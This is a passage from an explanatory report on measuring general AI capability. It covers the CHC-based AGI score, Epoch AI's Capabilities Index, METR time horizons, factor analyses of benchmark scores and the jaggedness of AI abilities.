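Averaging works better for people than for AI systems because human abilities tend to go together. IQ tests also add up subtest results, but few people do extremely well on most subtests and are unable to do one at all. Human abilities also depend on each other. Fourati cites research suggesting that limits on working memory and processing speed can impair reasoning. If the same is true of AI systems, a severe weakness in one domain will limit what they can do with their strengths.

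But a given task rarely needs all ten abilities. A system that translates contracts doesn't need to hear, so it would be strange to rate its general ability at zero because it can't. The stricter rule is even harder to defend for finer divisions. GPT-5 earned full marks for speech recognition and two-thirds of the marks for its voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or hearing the separate sounds in words. Fourati shows that a geometric mean of these parts reduces its auditory score from 60% to almost zero, although a model that transcribes speech well is useful for work that involves listening.

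Neither rule is right for every purpose. Reynolds accepts a weighted sum as a descriptive index but not where one kind of failure is unacceptable. For example, if a law firm will not tolerate invented citations, an assistant's high score in mathematics cannot make up for them. For a decision like this, a minimum score for each essential ability is more useful than any average. An average is better for tracking broad progress, and the arithmetic mean has the advantage of showing how many points came from each domain.

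Tools complicate the choice because they may replace a missing ability. A model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier work, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading is expensive and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated context, and that search can't replace a memory of private experience. These are good reasons to test memory separately, but weaker reasons to deny credit to a workaround that succeeds, since people also rely on notebooks and calendars. Under DeepMind's principle of judging what a system can do rather than how it does it, a successful workaround would earn credit, and an employer would probably agree if the test lasted as long as the job.

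### Whether a theory of people fits machines

CHC theory summarises how test scores vary among people, and AI systems may not vary in the same way. Reynolds points out that evaluators can use the theory to choose a broad set of tests without showing that machines share the human structure of abilities. Factor analysis of AI scores could test whether they do. People remember a list of digits using working memory, which also helps them follow an argument. A language model has the whole list in its input, so repeating it may reveal much less about the model's other abilities.

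*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) reports that some assessments designed for people give unreliable results with language models, and that models' self-reported traits can differ sharply from their behaviour. It recommends adapting psychology's measurement methods instead of reusing its questionnaires. Much of this criticism applies less to the AGI score, which relies mainly on tasks that a model can get right or wrong.

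Human abilities are still a sensible starting point because the definition is based on whether AI matches people. Aguilera Briones sees another advantage in the ten-domain structure. It comes from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a system fail it. However, the theory doesn't supply the AI tests or weights, so the researchers had to choose those themselves.

The results are sensitive to such choices. Jolakoski and colleagues sorted eight of GPT-5's domain scores into fluid and crystallized intelligence. The crystallized score was 66% with long-term memory storage and retrieval included, and about 97% without them. They also describe storage and retrieval as a single broad ability in current CHC theory, whereas the two are separate domains in the AGI score. Merging them would give GPT-5 20% for long-term memory and leave it with no zeros. Its arithmetic mean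 over the nine remaining domains would be 61%, close to the published total, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%.

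## Combining many benchmarks into one capability number

The AGI score gives equal weight to ten domains and requires testing each system on all of them. A composite index can use published benchmark results instead, but these are hard to combine because few systems have taken the same tests. Developers have little reason to run a 2026 model on grade-school word problems, where it would score close to 100%, or GPT-2 on research mathematics, where it would score close to zero. A plain average of each model's available scores would favour models that took easier tests.

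The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the systems together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind paid for the research and employs two of the paper's five authors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also reduces many results to one number, but expresses it in human working time.

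### Capability and difficulty on one scale

The index adapts item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In this theory each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were a single question. They predict its score with the logistic formula that also describes how benchmarks saturate:

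score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. The expected score is 50% when C equals D.

The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with slope a = 3 and difficulty D = 2.0, GPT-4 is 0.40 below the difficulty and should score about 23%, while GPT-5 is 0.65 above it and should score about 88%. If the difficulty were 0 instead, both models should score above 99%. That benchmark would be saturated, even though the models' capabilities still differ by 1.05.

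### Linking systems that never took the same test

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

For example, an old model might score 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new model 50% on a hard one. A third model might score 88% on the easy benchmark and 23% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 3, the third model is about 0.66 units above the old model and 0.40 units below the new one, so the new model is about 1.07 units above the old one.

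In practice the slopes are unknown too. The researchers' program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these provide few links. They didn't give the program release dates or the amount of computing power each developer used, so the steady rise in capability they found was not assumed in advance.

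The formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some of the errors follow a pattern, which is evidence that ability has more than one dimension. For example, Claude models do better on coding than their overall capability predicts.

With this method, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count roughly twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed. The newest benchmarks may also look harder than they are. Few models do well on them at first, so most of the data comes from the flat bottom of the curve, where difficulty is hard to estimate.

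### Choosing a zero and a unit

Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, C − D. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. The paper fixes both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

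Epoch AI's public index uses the same idea with different reference points. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. One unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the public index. Ratios on such a scale are meaningless, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The index in 2026

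According to Epoch AI's overview, its index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The current version estimates a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for differences between benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the values of two reference models, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

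Benchmarks with the same difficulty can differ in slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's public scale. A model needs to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability more sharply, but it is useful over a narrower range.

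The index has no maximum. GPT-5, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, scored about 150, so the leading models of December 2026 should score well above that. A model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI refits all the values together as new results arrive. Very small gaps between models mean little. In data from 2025, GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort, although high effort did better on both the mock AIME (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%).

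A model that is excellent in one field may have a low overall score. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall.

Combining benchmarks doesn't remove their faults. Developers can train models to do well on particular tests and can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI limits the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far these models are behind the best closed ones.

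### Measuring capability in human working time

The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
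2. Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and for signs that it ran out of tokens.
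4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If t is the length of a task, h is the 50% time horizon and a is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

For a system with h = 4 hours and a = 1, the chance of success is 50% on a four-hour task, 20% on a 16-hour task and 80% on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The formula is the same as the index's, with the logarithm of h in place of capability and the logarithm of t in place of difficulty.

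The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time a system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

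The human times are for people new to the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and expects someone who knows the project to be faster. An evaluator can't create a long task by stringing short ones together. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

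### The trend and the shortage of long tasks

Horizons have grown exponentially, but the doubling time depends on the period. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days for models released since 2019. With the original tasks, the doubling time was almost exactly the same over that period, but it was 165 days for models released since 2023. METR also saw a possible drop in the doubling time in 2024, from about seven months to about four.

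The individual horizons became much less certain as they grew. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, with Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

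The interval is wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the expanded set had few that the newest models could not do. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and small changes in the curve shift the estimate a lot. The human times for many of the longest tasks are also estimated rather than measured. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

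Longer tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. This doesn't include the cost of designing the tasks.

METR presented its next update in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,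 its staff considered none of the results useful.

The trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

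### How closely the two measures agree

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates, C, with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, and it predicted the others with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it tests software engineering, as many of METR's tasks do.

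The line gives this conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute |

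For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon about a third longer than the one METR measured. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The doubling time is then

12 · ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 4.1 months

The paper's main text puts it at around five months, but a footnote puts it at about four, which matches the formula. Five months would correspond to growth of 0.45 units a year, the lower end of the paper's 95% confidence interval.

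An R² of 0.85 is good evidence that the two measures rank models similarly, but weaker evidence that either one measures general capability. Models released years apart differ on almost every measure, so any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. Both measures also rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Horizons inferred from the index may overstate what AI can do in office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from applying the conversion to models stronger than those used to fit it, and part from differences between the companies' tasks and METR's. But METR also found that agents did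 worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. A horizon inferred from benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how much of an employee's day a system could take over.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times as large as the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the capability scale, C, but about 39 times as large in minutes of time horizon. A simple formula converts one scale into the other, yet C follows a fairly straight line over time while the horizon follows an exponential curve.

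Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is no reason to treat either picture as the true one. Determining whether AI progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, on which each step is an equal gain in ability. Lewis thinks that no such scale exists for AI and that existing measures are only ordinal.

Time horizons don't seem to be proportional to ability, though they look like the best candidate for a single capability number because hours have a real zero and a fixed size. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured ability, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because people need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them. For example, METR's own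 engineers maintained METR's code about ten times faster than outside contractors did, but few people would call them ten times as capable.

Counting doublings instead of minutes removes the absurd result, but the doublings may not be equal either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

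The steps of the index depend on the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since it changes the details more than the overall picture. (The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.)

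A bigger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, and METR's horizons also seemed to grow faster from that year. Around the same time, developers began releasing reasoning models, and researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Lewis argues that giving reasoning tests to reasoning models may have exaggerated the gain in both measures. METR's short and longer tasks come from different collections, and the apparent acceleration starts roughly where models move from one to the other. Lewis admits that the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive, but it is consistent with the results from WeirdML, a single unchanged benchmark that showed no such acceleration.

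Epoch AI considers a score on the index meaningless in isolation but comparisons between scores informative. It also says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The claim that equal rises are equally impressive, which Lewis criticises, depends on the logistic curve. The claim that comparisons are informative holds up well, because no single benchmark could have tracked progress from the models of 2023 to those of 2026, and a common scale can put those models in order even if its steps are unequal. Index scores can also be converted back into results on particular benchmarks. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, got 7% on the mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5, at 150, got 87% and 25%.

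Some uses of the scale require only that it put models in the right order. If two models have the same capability and one needed a tenth of the computing power to train, its developer has found a more efficient method, however much capability a point represents. Claims about acceleration also depend on the size of a point. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores, and the figure of 1.9 is meaningful only if a point on that scale represented about the same gain before and after October 2025. Random variation can also be mistaken for acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested their own detection method on simulated data, it usually found a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also falsely detected acceleration in an average of 38% of the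 cases where progress had been steady.

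## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

An index like Epoch AI's gives each system a single capability number. This is a good summary only if systems that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found positive correlations between scores on very different mental tests and attributed them to general intelligence, or g. Researchers now apply his approach to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between systems' scores.

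### How factor analysis works

The analysis starts from a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, while 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), published such a table for 591 language models and 12 tests. These are three of the tests:

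| | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 |

Models that were good at history also tended to be good at arithmetic and at everyday situations. Principal component analysis summarises this pattern by finding the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Researchers usually subtract each test's average first and divide by its standard deviation (its typical spread), so that every test counts equally. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the first component accounts for at least this share of the total variance:

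(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

The three tests above have an average correlation of 0.69, so the first component accounts for at least 79% of the variance. Three uncorrelated tests would still give 33%, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

Factor analysis separates the variation that a test shares with other tests from the variation that belongs to that test alone. With a single factor, the standardised score of system j on test i is

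z_ij = λ_i · g_j + e_ij

Here g_j is the system's level on the factor, the loading λ_i is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e_ij is everything specific to the test, including measurement error. The squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. Principal component analysis has no error term. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that the oddities of one benchmark, such as its wording or answer format, can therefore distort the estimate of capability.

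Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random data of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce.

If one factor explains 75% of the variance, predicting systems' scores from their levels on that factor gives a quarter of the squared error of guessing the average every time, so the typical error is half as large. This figure applies only to the systems and tests studied. Adding some weak old models to a group of strong new ones usually raises it, because the old models do worse on everything. The percentage does not show what causes the factor or how general any one system is.

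### How strong the common factor is

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every correlation between test scores was positive, averaging 0.73, and a single general factor explained 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

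Part of this difference comes from the tests. Benchmarks can contain thousands of questions because models don't get tired, and longer tests give more reliable scores. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, so they covered a narrower range than a full intelligence test. The researchers therefore called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement.

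Most of those models were small, and all are now out of date, but the pattern has persisted in newer ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, although it gives the number of benchmarks as 15 when describing its method. (A rank correlation compares only the order in which two tests place the models.) The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

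*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports the highest of these figures for recent models. Zhu used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026 and treated each model at each effort setting as a separate configuration. Across the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks studied, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

The researchers calculated the figures of 66%, 75% and 79.4% in different ways, so the increase does not show that the general factor is getting stronger. Ilić and Gignac's 66% comes from a factor model that set aside variation specific to each test. Their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so by the formula above, a principal component analysis of the same data would have given at least 75%.

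### Why two tests of economic benchmarks disagree

Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks are meant to represent paid work. GDPval covers professional tasks, Terminal-Bench covers tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools over many steps. Companies use results like these to choose a model, so it matters whether the four measure anything the academic benchmarks miss. Zhu tested this in two ways and got opposite answers.

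In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, with or without an adjustment for the models' release dates. A factor's size is its eigenvalue, which averages 1 for standardised tests. In a sample of 96, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to stand out from chance, and the largest candidate reached only 0.91.

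For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden ones, while three separate factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% confidence interval excluded zero overall and for three of the four hidden benchmarks individually.

The results differ because one test checks whether a second dimension can be distinguished from chance, while the other checks whether it improves predictions. In a sample of 96, a weak second dimension may be too small to distinguish from chance and still improve predictions slightly but consistently. Similarly, a teacher might predict a pupil's physics grade better from separate averages for sciences and languages than from one overall average, even if the class is too small to prove that science is a separate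 ability.

Zhu's predictive result is modest evidence for more than one dimension, but it does not show that economic work is one of them. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the single average did, by a slightly larger mean margin than for the four economic benchmarks, and the scores used to predict each economic benchmark included those of the other three economic benchmarks. The result also depends on the statistical method, since three factors did better with the linear methods, which fitted the data best, while the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

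### Evidence for further dimensions

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the company's index. The first component captured about half the variance, less than in the other studies. This may be because the benchmarks were more varied, including tests of video understanding and computer use. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

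The second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest level of FrontierMath. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so the component probably reflects a real difference in what developers worked on.

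Kearns had far more data, with results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors in this model explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

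Kearns attributes the change to separating model size from ability, but most of it seems to come from the curve. A version with the curve but without model size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). Such a curve doesn't always weaken the first factor. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the leaderboard scores, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Kearns has better evidence for the role of size from a simpler calculation. Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

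The general factor may also have weakened over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to developers beginning to specialise, after at first all taking the same approach of building larger models.

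Each of those periods has only seven models with complete data, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the fall. Saturation may have contributed as well, because noisier differences between models lower the correlations. For models released after September 2024, Krakauer had just four complete sets of scores, on four benchmarks, and a second factor did not pass parallel analysis in any of the groups large enough to test. (The paper also attributes 28 pairwise correlations to six benchmarks in one sentence. Six benchmarks yield 15 pairs, and the 28 belong to a set of eight.)

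Researchers who do find several factors disagree on the number. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three in the results of 29 early language models on 27 tasks, while *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identifies eight. Zhu attributes part of this disagreement to the rules researchers use to decide how many factors to keep. The choice between factor analysis and principal components also matters. *From Benchmarks to Skills* applied both to the same data, and the two methods' rankings of the models along corresponding dimensions had correlations of only 0.49 to 0.73. The general factor is therefore much better established than any list of more specific abilities.

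### Why the factor is so strong

Models differ greatly in age and size, and newer, larger models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If nothing else connected the two benchmarks, their shared trend would still give them a correlation of about

√(0.47 × 0.72) ≈ 0.58

But release date does not explain the whole factor. After Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.47, and the first component's share across all 19 models with complete data fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no reduction. Zhu also points out that the adjustment removes real progress, since later models have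 better data and training methods.

Benchmarks also overlap in what they require. Ilić and Gignac's composite tests of health and of ethics had a correlation of 0.98, so the ethics test added almost no information about how the models differed. Zhu's main analysis used only tests without images, because too few models had taken the leaderboard's one test with images. Similar subject matter can't be the main reason scores correlate, because Epoch AI found correlations nearly as high between categories as within them. But a coding test and a science test may share other demands, such as reading long instructions and giving the answer in the right format.

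A strong factor could also arise because developers train their models for the same tests. Epoch AI contrasts two possibilities, "deep" and "contingent", which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that have all of them, so developers work to improve each one.

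The history of AI includes examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained mainly to predict text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence, but notes that such training might also improve performance on other tasks.

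The difference matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. If the factor is deep, a model with a high index score should do well at an unfamiliar kind of work, but if it is contingent, the model may do badly until its developer invests in that work. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on, but outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

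Factor analysis cannot settle this question by itself, and psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor could appear without a single general ability, if each mental test drew on many small processes and different tests shared some of them. Date, overlap and common training targets could all contribute to the factor in AI, and existing studies don't separate their effects well enough to show how much each one matters.

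### A common factor and even ability

Even a perfect general factor would not mean that AI systems have balanced abilities. Imagine four systems, each released a year after the last, and a group of adults who take the same two tests:

| Test-taker | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 10% |
| System B | 70% | 20% |
| System C | 80% | 30% |
| System D | 90% | 40% |
| Average adult | 60% | 60% |

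Across the four systems, the correlation between mathematics and vision scores is exactly 1, and one factor explains 100% of the variance. Yet compared with people, every system is much weaker in vision than in mathematics. System D, for example, scores 30 points above the average adult in mathematics and 20 points below in vision.

The analysis misses this because it begins by subtracting each test's average. The four systems average 75% in mathematics and 25% in vision, but after subtraction their results are −15, −5, 5 and 15 on both tests. The factor therefore describes how the systems differ from one another and contains no information about their shared weakness in vision.

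AI systems can also have nearly even abilities by human standards when their scores share no common factor. Suppose that adults average 80% on both of two tests, and that four systems score 79% and 79%, 79% and 81%, 81% and 79%, and 81% and 81%. The correlation between the tests is zero, so there is no common factor, but each system is within one percentage point of the adult average on both tests.

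Intelligence tests score each person relative to the population, so the average person's scores are equal across subtests by definition. AI benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers. A factor analysis of those percentages compares models only with other models, so it can't show whether a model is equally capable at different tasks.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a weakness that ten models shared. They gave the models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and working out a sorting rule that changes without warning. The models did better with text than with images on all three. People averaged 81% on the pattern test with images and about 44% with text, and did about equally well in both formats on the search test. The models' average score on the new tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard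 benchmarks, so the strongest models overall were usually the strongest here too, even though the group as a whole had trouble with images. The human samples were small, with 9 to 11 people in the researchers' own tests.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows mathematically that a set of benchmarks can reveal a dimension of capability only if the benchmarks test it and the models differ on it. In the AGI score based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for long-term memory storage. That domain would contribute nothing to an analysis of how the two models differ, although it was GPT-5's worst result. A sample of n models can provide evidence for at most n − 1 dimensions, however many exist.

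A single scale that works well for models can fail when people are added to the sample. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both groups. A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index includes several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and replaces the single capability number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. By late August, the leading models scored above every human group on the scientific scale. On fluid intelligence, they scored around the level of a skilled generalist and below the experts.

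The four scales are less certain than the mismatch that led to them. Only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different scales until its designers added assumptions. These included that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the leading models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

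## What a single scale hides when abilities are uneven

Jaggedness is unevenness in a system's abilities compared with the human pattern. A person who can win a mathematics competition can almost certainly count the people in a photograph, but an AI system may win the competition and get the count wrong. Even if one general factor explains most of the differences between AI systems, they can all share the same odd mix of strengths and weaknesses.

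A single level or index hides a system's uneven abilities. People who rely on it may assume a system is safe because its overall level is low, even if it has one dangerous skill, or trust a system with a job because its overall level is high, even if it lacks a skill the job requires.

### An experiment with consultants

The word "jagged" caught on after Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and described it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 tasks that ranged from first ideas to a press release. The rest had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet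 and notes from staff interviews.

Professionals at the firm designed both assignments to resemble its normal work and be about equally complex. But the researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could do the shoe tasks well and would tend to get the brand question wrong. The spreadsheet for the brand question looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews.

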